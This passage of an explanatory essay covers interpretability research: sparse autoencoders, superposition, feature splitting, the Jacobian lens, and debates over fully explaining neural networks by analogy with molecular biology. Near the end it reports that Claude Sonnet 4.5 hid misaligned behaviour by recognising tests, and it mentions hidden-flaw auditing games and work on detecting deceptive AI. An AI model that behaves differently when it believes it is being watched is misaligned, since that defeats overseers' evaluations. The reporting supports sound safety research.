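The network stores the active features by adding up their directions. A later layer reads a feature by multiplying each stored number by the matching number in that feature's direction, adding the products, and replacing a negative result with zero. If only A is active, the stored numbers are (1, 0). The reading for A is 1, and those for B and C are −0.5, which become zero, so all three are correct. If A and B are both active, the stored numbers are (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both features appear at half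 strength. If all three are active, their directions add up to (0, 0), so all three readings are zero.

The scheme therefore works well only if the features are sparse, meaning rarely active. Suppose each is active a tenth of the time, independently of the others. The chance that exactly one is active is 3 × 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.243, and the chance that two or three are active is 0.028. When at least one feature is active, the readings are exactly right about 90 per cent of the time. A network that reserved one number for A and the other for B could not store C.

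In this example, neither stored number stands for a single feature. The first is positive for A and negative for B and C. But each feature has a definite direction that a researcher could use if they knew it.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features in two numbers. When the features were usually active, the networks stored the two most important and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the networks stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, they stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The number of directions that are nearly at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so a large model has room for far more features than neurons. The group showed that small networks can store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition, but said it was very unclear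 how much this applies to real networks.

### How a sparse autoencoder looks for features

If features are directions, researchers need a way to find them without knowing what they stand for. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns a set of activations, h, into a much longer list of feature strengths, z, most of them zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild h by adding up the features' directions, each multiplied by its strength. The list of directions, D, is called a dictionary. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary to reduce, on average, the loss

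‖h − (b + Dz)‖² + λ Σ |z|

where b is a constant offset. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second adds up all the feature strengths and multiplies the total by λ, a number that the researchers choose, so it penalises the autoencoder for using many features or strong ones.

The example with three features shows why this can work. A dictionary with the four directions right, left, up and down can rebuild every stored pair of numbers exactly. But describing B with it takes 0.5 of "left" and 0.87 of "up", a total of 1.37, whereas a dictionary that contains B's direction can describe B with a total of 1. The penalty therefore favours the directions that the network uses.

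The sparsity penalty also makes the measured strengths too low. If a feature's true strength is 1 and the autoencoder assigns it strength z, the loss is (1 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the autoencoder assigns 0.9. Many newer versions avoid this by keeping a fixed number, k, of the strongest features and setting the rest to zero.

People can recognise many of the features that sparse autoencoders find. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and nearby features represented Alcatraz and other places in San Francisco. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes an "ambitious dream" of listing all of a model's features and using the list to guarantee that the model will not do anything dangerous, such as deceive people. Such a list would be a network's equivalent of the genetic code's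 table of sixty-four codons.

### Features that split

Researchers decide in advance how many features a dictionary has. In a larger dictionary, a general feature often splits into several specific ones, as happened to a broad San Francisco feature in a smaller dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. If the units are real, the larger dictionary should instead keep the smaller one's features and add new ones. Splitting raises the question of whether features ever reach indivisible units, as genes did in Benzer's crosses.

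Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that neural networks have discrete units. They assume that each set of activations is a sum of a few features from a much longer list, and that these features occur in varied enough combinations. Under these assumptions, they prove that the list is essentially unique, and that any shorter list that reproduces the activations exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many features at a time. They also prove that dictionaries trained with a suitable k recover the most common features first.

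This theory predicts that a general feature lost through splitting will return when the dictionary is large enough. They tested this prediction on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. The table shows how often one model's feature for words beginning with "a" was active on three groups of such words.

| Features in the dictionary | Words in "ab" | Words in "ap" | Words in "as" |
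|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

They explain the dip with an example. A dictionary with only two features for pets does best with "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", so neither feature is active for all pets. With three, it can have "pet", "dog" and "cat". The dip disappeared when the researchers let the smaller dictionaries use as many features at once as the largest one, so splitting may partly result from setting k too low.

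But setting k too high can also make an autoencoder miss features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes a test on artificial data with 128 known features. An autoencoder that kept 20 features at a time recovered 98.4 per cent of them, while one that kept 50 recovered only 23.4 per cent. Nobody knows the right value of k for a language model.

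### Two runs, two lists

Training a sparse autoencoder starts from random numbers, which should not affect the result if there is only one list of features to find. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations, changing only the random starting point. They matched the features of the two autoencoders in each pair to make the overall similarity as high as possible. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle).

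By this test, two dictionaries for the small model Pythia-160M shared 42 per cent of their features, and two larger ones for Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these were still easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. A single run therefore misses features that people would recognise. Older autoencoders trained with the penalty on feature strengths shared a larger proportion of their features, so the overlap depends partly on the design.

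Too little training data explains some of this disagreement. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B with one trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2 per cent of the features matched closely after 5 million tokens, and 29 per cent after 50 million, although the reconstructions were already nearly as good. So a low reconstruction error doesn't show that an autoencoder has found the right features. More data may not be enough, however, because Paulo and Belrose's Pythia dictionaries still differed after training on 8 billion tokens each.

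Ghosh and colleagues also mention a finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that makes the disagreement less serious. The features that change from run to run contribute little to the reconstruction, and they fall within small groups of dimensions that do recur. Two runs may therefore find the same region of the activations but divide it differently. If so, the region is a better candidate for a unit than the individual feature.

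Peng and colleagues found more agreement, at least between dictionaries of different sizes. About 70 per cent of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 features had a match in every larger one, up to 131,072. Between dictionaries trained on different collections of text, 26 to 59 per cent matched. That range includes both of Paulo and Belrose's percentages, but the two papers draw opposite conclusions. Peng's group compares its figures with those for principal component analysis, an older method that gave a median match of 1 per cent, while Paulo and Belrose compare theirs with the 100 per cent expected of a universal list. Both comparisons are fair, since the overlap is far more than chance would produce but still far too small to treat one dictionary as the table of a model's units.

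Peng's theory also gives only a weak guarantee. If the frequency of features falls with the square of their rank, the number of features a dictionary is guaranteed to recover grows only with the square root of its size, so a dictionary four times as large is guaranteed to recover only twice as many. In simulations, the autoencoders did much better than the guarantee.

### What the lists leave out

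A sparse autoencoder never rebuilds the activations perfectly. The remainder, like the error nodes in Lindsey's graphs, has effects that no feature explains. It can also spoil an experiment. If a researcher changes one feature and puts the rebuilt activations into the model, the remainder is lost as well, and the output may change for that reason. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the difference to the original activations:

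h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

where z′ contains the changed strengths. This separates the effect of the feature from the effect of the error, but the remainder is still unexplained.

Some quantities may not be single directions. For example, neither the sine nor the cosine alone identifies a number's position on the clocks in Nanda's network. If an autoencoder describes points on a circle with evenly spaced directions and can use only one at a time, the point halfway between two neighbours is the hardest to rebuild. The squared error there is sin²(15°) ≈ 6.7 per cent with 12 directions, 1.7 per cent with 24 and 0.4 per cent with 48. Adding directions keeps improving the fit, but no number of them is the correct one, because the unit is the circle. Paulo and Belrose suggest that different runs may divide such shapes in different ways.

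Peng's group replies that ordinary features can produce curves if their strengths vary together. The group found small sets of features that trace the curves on which an embedding model places dates and colours. On this account, the units are still single directions, but a researcher who looked at them one at a time would miss the order of the dates.

Sparse autoencoders have also done worse than simpler methods on some practical tasks. Lamsiyah's survey describes an experiment by Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), who tried to make Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language. Changing the activations along a direction calculated from average activations scored 84.5 on a combined measure of language and relevance, while the equivalent method with autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two methods acted on different layers, so the features may not be the only cause of the difference. Kantamneni and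 colleagues found that the apparent advantage of autoencoder features in text classification shrank when the comparison included better classifiers trained on the original activations. These results weaken the case for the features as tools more than the case for them as units, because a model's output language may depend on many units at once. Autoencoder features can still help researchers discover concepts that they did not know to look for.

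### Units taken from the model's vocabulary

The swap of Texas for California showed that researchers can change some features and correctly predict the result. In July 2026, Gurnee and others at Anthropic went further with a list that does not depend on a random start. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* looks for one direction for each token in the model's own vocabulary.

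To find these directions, the group measured how a tiny change in the activations at one layer affects the activations at the last layer, for the current token and all later ones. It averaged the result over a thousand texts:

J = average of ∂h(last layer) / ∂h(this layer)

The model has a table of weights that turns its last activations into a score for every token. Multiplying this table by J gives, for each token, the direction that most increases the model's general tendency to output it, now or later. Averaging over texts matters because a change might make the model output "spider" in one text for reasons specific to that text. The group calls the method the Jacobian lens and calls the combinations of a few such directions the J-space.

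When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. Swapping the "spider" part of the activations for an "ant" part changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swapping the intermediate word produced the predicted answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. These swaps took effect earlier in the network than swaps of the answers did, which suggests that they didn't work merely because the "spider" direction contained some of the answer "8".

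A model can also hold information about the same thing outside these directions. The group gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The J-space thus resembles the global workspace in a theory from neuroscience, a limited store that many brain processes can use while others run without it. The group takes no position on whether models have experiences.

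The J-space is an incomplete list of units. About 25 of its directions are typically active at once, and they never account for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the activations. The lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token. Most features from sparse autoencoders lie largely outside the J-space, and many of those involve syntax and other routine processing.

### What would count as finding the units

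Researchers would have good reason to believe in a list of units if independent methods produced the same list and if it predicted the results of interventions not used to make it. The codon table passed both tests when researchers checked it against Khorana's repeating RNAs and mutant proteins.

For networks, the agreement so far is partial. Peng's group compared its largest dictionaries for two embedding models from different companies. About 11,000 of the 131,072 features, or 8 per cent, had closely matching activations. These include features for mechanical bearings and for trade tariffs, and matches this specific are unlikely to be chance. But both dictionaries came from sparse autoencoders, which might impose similar divisions on any activations. Lamsiyah's survey describes a check by Heap and colleagues, who applied sparse autoencoders to networks with random weights. In several settings,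 the features scored about as well for interpretability as those from trained networks. A feature that people can easily describe may therefore not be something the network learned.

The Anthropic group made a more independent comparison. For 90 two-step questions, it found a direction for the unspoken intermediate concept without using the lens, by averaging activations over other texts that implied the same concept. It then split this direction into parts inside and outside the J-space. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as predicted in 61 per cent of cases, compared with 28 per cent for the outside part, even though the inside part made up only about 10 to 15 per cent of the direction's variation. The two methods therefore overlap only in a small component, which has most of the effect.

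A unit should also have the same meaning in different contexts, as UUU means phenylalanine wherever it occurs in frame. The group tested this by making the same swap in different questions. If a direction stands for France, replacing it with China's should change the capital, language and continent the model gives. Across sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the group doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers. They failed mostly where the original concept had been only weakly present in the J-space, so researchers can partly predict which swaps will work.

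## What researchers infer from biology about the pace of interpretability

Some researchers who hope to explain neural networks completely take encouragement from the history of biology. Put as an argument, the reasoning is:

1. Natural selection did not shape cells for people to understand, and cells looked hopelessly complicated to early biologists.
2. Biologists still explained many of their mechanisms well enough to change them and predict the result.
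3. Training does not shape networks for people to understand either, but both processes work under constraints, so the same patterns keep recurring.
4. Experiments on networks are much faster and more exact than experiments on cells.
5. Therefore people can explain networks, and sooner than biologists explained cells.

Recurring patterns are the main reason researchers hope neural networks can be explained at all. Researchers hope to do it quickly because experiments on networks are faster than experiments in biology, and because they assume, without saying so, that slow experiments were what held biologists up.

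Gurnee and colleagues accept all four premises in an appendix to their 2023 paper on searching for features in neurons. An organism has limited energy and space and builds everything from the same few kinds of molecule, while a network has a limited number of weights and can carry out only the calculations its design allows. The researchers name molecular biology, genetics and neuroscience as fields whose pioneers faced similar confusion, but mention neither the deciphering of the genetic code nor the lac operon.

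The researchers conclude that people can fully interpret neural networks, with "a comparable amount of effort" to interpreting living systems. This does not mean the work will be quick. Biologists completed the codon table five years after identifying the first codon, but they still do not know what controls most of the genes in *E. coli*.

Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the 2023 paper and led the work on modular addition, has since become more pessimistic. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with him, reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the programme is "probably dead". In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda explained why his team at Google DeepMind had turned to other goals.

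### Patterns that recur in cells

John Wentworth argues from gene regulation in a 2019 *Book Review* of Uri Alon's *An Introduction to Systems Biology*. He used to think there was no reason to expect organisms or deep neural networks to have structure that people could understand, and Alon's book helped change his mind. He mentions the lactose genes of *E. coli*, but his best evidence is a count of the connections between genes.

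Alon's map of gene regulation in *E. coli* has 424 nodes and 519 connections. If the connections were random, each would have a chance of 1 in 424 of leading back to the node it started from, so one would expect

519/424 ≈ 1.2

such loops. The real map has 40. Another pattern, in which one regulator controls a second and both control the same gene, occurs 42 times, compared with about 1.7 expected by chance.

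Wentworth's explanation is that a cell has to work reliably despite random disturbances, and few designs can do this. A part that seems arbitrary can make sense once someone knows what problem it solves. Ribosomes, for example, spend energy on a step that looks wasteful while reading a codon. The step creates a delay, during which a wrong transfer RNA is more likely to fall off than the right one, so the ribosome makes fewer mistakes.

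The counts are good evidence that the wiring is not random, but they do not show what a particular connection does. A book about design principles also has to draw its examples from mechanisms that researchers have already explained. Wentworth's argument is about whether people can understand such systems, not how long that will take.

### The argument from complexity

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that networks have mechanisms simple enough for people to grasp. They regard AI models as complex systems, like the weather or the mind, in which huge numbers of weak connections together produce the behaviour. They point out that meteorologists do not track single molecules, and argue that it would be hopeless to explain living things from subatomic particles.

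Jacob and Monod, however, worked with genes and enzymes, and had the right diagram of the lac operon before anyone knew what the repressor was made of. Their success supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's advice to choose a higher level of description, but it also counts against giving up on mechanisms, because the operon is a mechanism. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend an alternative, which Hendrycks helped develop, that studies patterns of activity across many neurons. Features are also such patterns, so the two sides are closer than the title of Hendrycks and Hiscott's paper suggests.

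Their argument from size is harder to answer. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind is perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, which is a billion times smaller. If such a short explanation were enough, they argue, the model could probably have been much smaller too. A summary would also leave out rare cases, where they expect many of the dangers to be.

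The genetic code shows both the strength and the limits of this argument. The genome of *E. coli* has 4.6 million base pairs, or 9.2 million bits at two bits each, while the codon table holds only about 281 bits. The table is short because it is a rule for reading genes and does not contain the genes. Similarly, the rule an induction head follows fits in a sentence, but no short rule would let anyone deduce that Dallas is in Texas. Researchers may therefore find brief explanations of how a model uses what it has learned, even if a full account of what it has learned is as long as the model.

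Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record, calling its returns "roughly nonexistent". In one of their examples, DeepMind researchers spent months on the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla and found a group of neurons that seemed to be involved in one task. When the format of the task changed slightly, those neurons did the job less well. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, from Stanford, replies that the discovery of induction heads helped researchers design better state space models, an alternative to transformers. That is a real return for people who build models, but it does not show that anyone can explain a large one.

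### Target dates

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that the company aimed for interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. His own, more cautious bet was that a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models would exist within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. But he thought that AI as capable as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, so he described a race between interpretability and the models' intelligence.

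Amodei compares the tool he wants to a medical scan, which can detect a problem without explaining the system. Similarly, researchers can tell from a plate of strain K that a phage has a damaged rII gene without knowing what the gene's protein does. Anthropic could therefore reach its goal without reverse engineering a model.

It will be difficult to tell whether Anthropic has succeeded, because without a list of all the problems in a model, nobody can say what "most" of them would be. One solution is to plant a problem. Amodei describes an experiment in which one team gave a model a hidden flaw and several others found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) praises a test of this type but notes that a good search could find the answer, because the investigators' documents included some obviously suspicious ones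 from the model's training.

The DeepMind team no longer aims at complete reverse engineering, which it says still seems "far out of reach". It cites superposition, the persistent errors of sparse autoencoders, and backup parts that make ablations hard to interpret. It prefers work that could be useful within about ten years and has a clear test of success. Its main example is a problem Anthropic had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in existing tests, but only because it had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with recognising tests from its activations, the model misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. They found the direction by comparing a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not produce a better one.

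Leo Gao of OpenAI, the first author of the work on sparse networks, defended the larger goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. He compares full understanding to a debugger, which lets programmers watch a program run step by step instead of guessing from its output. He gives no date and admits that full understanding "might not even be possible". One milestone he hopes for is an interpretable version of GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018. He also says every current method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests of an explanation, so researchers have to measure progress with weaker tests.

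One reader objected that Gao's goal is unattainable because nobody could hold every detail of a model in mind. To answer even one question with certainty, a researcher would have to show that nothing hidden elsewhere in the network makes the answer wrong.

None of these writers bases an argument on the genetic code, and only Wentworth bases one on gene regulation.

| Who | Use of biology | Can people explain networks fully? | Time given |
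|---|---|---|---|
| Wentworth | Gene regulation | Expects understandable structure | None |
| Gurnee and colleagues | Biology in general | Yes | Effort comparable to biology's |
| Amodei | Comparisons with a brain scan and a bacterial colony | Aims mainly at diagnosis | 2027 as a goal, 2030 to 2035 as a bet |
| Hendrycks and Hiscott | Complex systems in general | Probably not | None |
| Google DeepMind | None in its main argument | Not soon, if ever | Useful results within about ten years |
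| Gao | None | Perhaps | None |

Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* expresses confidence that researchers can build the necessary tools before superintelligent models are in wide use. Goodfire is an interpretability company, so it has a commercial interest in that being true.

A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asks what would have happened if Newton or Darwin had considered only plans that would work within ten years. The history of molecular biology supports both sides. Monod's growth curves of 1940 led to the operon only after twenty-one years. But Nirenberg made his breakthrough after he gave up on penicillinase and chose a measurement with a clearer result, much as the DeepMind team advises.

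### Faster experiments and changing models

Fast experiments shorten a project only to the extent that experiments were taking up the time. Suppose that they take a fraction p of it, and that working on networks makes them s times as fast. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − p + p/s)

With s = 1,000, the overall speedup is about 10 if p is 0.9, but only about 2 if p is 0.5. The time not spent on experiments goes to deciding what to test and interpreting the results. For example, Nirenberg's fast experiments did not reveal the order of the bases until his group had a new kind of test. Interpretability researchers have had fast, exact experiments from the beginning, but the DeepMind team is still disappointed with the progress towards reverse engineering.

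The pace matters more for networks than it did for bacteria, because companies replace their models within months. A codon that Nirenberg's group assigned in 1961 still has the same meaning today. Lindsey's group published its study of Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025, and by July 2026 researchers at Anthropic were experimenting on Haiku 4.5. When they swapped one intermediate concept for another, the newer model's answer often changed as expected, so it also appears to answer many questions in two steps, working out an intermediate concept first. Both models may use the same general strategy, but researchers had to test for it again, and a detailed diagram of the old model might not fit the new one.

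Google DeepMind's team concedes that much of the field's work does not transfer well to new kinds of model. It therefore favours recent models, and topics such as superposition that have stayed relevant for years. It is wary of tiny models and GPT-2 small, whose mechanisms may be unique to them. Gao also expects future AI to look very different, but he sees this as a reason to seek deeper understanding, because someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to notice when it is about to fail on a new model.

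### Handing the work to AI

A rough calculation shows why many researchers want AI systems to do some of the interpreting. Amodei expects a model to contain millions of circuits. Gao's group needed about a day for each of the simple ones that it examined by hand. At that rate, a single million would take

1,000,000 / 250 = 4,000

working years. Wiblin puts the number of people in the field at hundreds. Four hundred of them would need ten years, by which time the model would be long out of use. Ordinary models are also harder to read than Gao's sparse ones, so even this is probably optimistic.

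AI systems already do part of the work. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet and used an AI system to describe what they represent. Amodei thinks, however, that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. The DeepMind team reports that AI agents can now carry out some of its investigations. A reader who sided with Gao suggested calling a line of research promising if it could lead somewhere with ten years of effort and perhaps a great deal of AI labour. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* is more pessimistic about safeguards against superintelligence. It lists three options: not building superintelligence, relying on less capable automated researchers to find better methods, or deploying superintelligence without fully reliable protection.

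The comparison with Nirenberg suggests that the field needs faster thinking as well as faster experiments, and automation would speed up both. But an AI system can also produce false explanations quickly. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, which criticizes the DeepMind team's approach, discusses methods that use a language model to describe another model's activations. The describing model may make up thoughts that the other model never had, and researchers cannot trace which part of the activations led to a given statement.

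Researchers can guard against this by testing each explanation on new cases, as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim did with the rules that a language model wrote for individual weights. Most of the rules failed, but without the test they might have looked as convincing as the ones that passed.
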